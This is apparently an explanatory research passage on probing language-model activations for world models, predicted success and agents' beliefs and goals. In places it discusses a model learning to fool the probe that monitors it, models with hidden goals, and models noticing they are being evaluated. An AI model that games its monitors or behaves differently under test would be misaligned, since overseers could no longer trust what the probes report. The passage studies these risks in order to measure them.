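This helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models track the world. In Othello, the legal moves nearly determine the board, so a network that needs only the legal moves will appear to have a full model of the game. It also fits Arghal and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-20B's map became harder to decode after the model had reasoned its way to a move.

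However, the choice of activations favours this conclusion. A model about to name its next action has to represent that action somewhere near the output, but it can attend to the prompt for everything else, so the missing facts might still be readable at earlier tokens. The method also requires a task whose rules and rewards the researcher can write down, so nobody can compute $Q^*$ for a chat model that is supposed to be helpful.

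### Probing for the chance of success

Some quantities about a model's future can be measured even though nobody can see them in the text. One is the probability that it will get the answer right. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict this from activations, using automatically graded answers as labels. If $s_t$ is a partly written answer and $r$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of $s_t$ is

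$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s_t\,]$$

They also trained probes to predict how much each new paragraph changes that value. Ignoring the discount factor in their formula, the change is

$$\delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

The labels for $\delta_t$ come from having the model finish the answer several times from each point. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 6 of 8 succeed after it, the label is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A paragraph containing a mistake would get a negative label. This takes computing time but no human judgement.

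Less than 1% of the activations at a layer were enough for these predictions. Xu and colleagues set the most important 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, editing one early layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. When they removed random activations instead, accuracy was 74.6%. In one layer, removing the most important activations lowered scores on two other reasoning tests by 40.2 and 16.0 points but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

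This result suggests that part of the network is devoted to reward, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Alternatively, some of the removed activations may be unusually large, so removing them would disrupt many computations. This damage might affect long chains of reasoning more than short factual answers, because each error affects the steps after it.

The value probe predicts only modestly well at the start of an answer. Across four models and two tests, its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. On the smallest model, question length did better on both tests. By the end of the answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8. The probe for changes in value was more useful. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted gain. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1%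 with random picks and 67.3% when the model judged its own versions.

Xu and colleagues used this probe to choose between drafts, not to train the model. Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing the underlying behaviour.

The method is limited as a way to identify a model's goals, because a high reading means that the model is likely to satisfy the grader, not that doing so is its goal. A model with a hidden goal would presumably also estimate its progress towards that goal internally, but researchers would have to know the goal before they could grade that progress.

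### Agents in worlds that keep records

The last two approaches take their labels from tasks that a program can check, and the same could be done on a larger scale for language-model agents. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an agent might have to find a mug and put it on a desk, and the simulator tracks the mug's location after every step. In a coding agent's environment, a program can check which files exist and which tests pass. Labels could be generated automatically from each run, as they were from each Sokoban episode.

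Researchers would still have to choose the variables. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests one way to do this, although it isn't about probes. Its method learns programs that reduce an agent's text history to a short list of facts. For finding and placing objects in ALFWorld, the list covers the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the stage of the task. Hiding a group of these facts from the agent significantly lowered its success for seven of the eight groups tested, by up to 36.1 percentage points. The facts in those seven groups are good candidates for probes because the agent's success depends on them.

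A simulator could also separate what an agent believes from what is true. Suppose the agent sees the mug in a drawer and leaves the room, and the researchers then move the mug to a shelf. The true label is now "shelf", but what the agent has seen implies "drawer". If the agent goes back to the drawer to fetch the mug, its action confirms "drawer" as the label for its belief. A probe that outputs "drawer" in many such cases is reading something much closer to a belief than a probe used only on cases where the belief and the truth match.

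Goals are harder to probe for, because a probe can score well by detecting the instructions in the prompt. Researchers could instead train language model agents in the same environment with different rewards, without describing the rewards in the prompt, and then change the environment so that the agents' goals lead to different actions. This would be like the test of moving the maze exit, but with language models in place of the maze agent. The probe's labels would come from where each agent goes after the change.

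Successful probing in a household simulator wouldn't guarantee success in ordinary work. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about Othello. Later work found similar board representations in larger language models, but tracking a board doesn't guarantee that a model could track the wider world, which is open-ended, noisy and partly random. An agent negotiating a contract doesn't have the simulator's fixed list of objects, and two sensible people may disagree about what the other side wants. If Li, Cao and Cheung are right that models keep mainly what a task requires, the concept a probe learned to detect in the simulator may not even be present in the negotiation.

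Models may also treat simulators as tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release trial, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. A probe trained only on such runs could come to depend on representations that arise when the model thinks it is being tested.

Researchers can measure part of this risk by training a probe on several environments and testing it on one they left out. They can then test it on records of real work, where they can still check a few facts, such as whether a file the agent says it saved exists. Real work offers no comparable record of an agent's reasons, so a probe for goals would have to rely on what it learned in the simulators.
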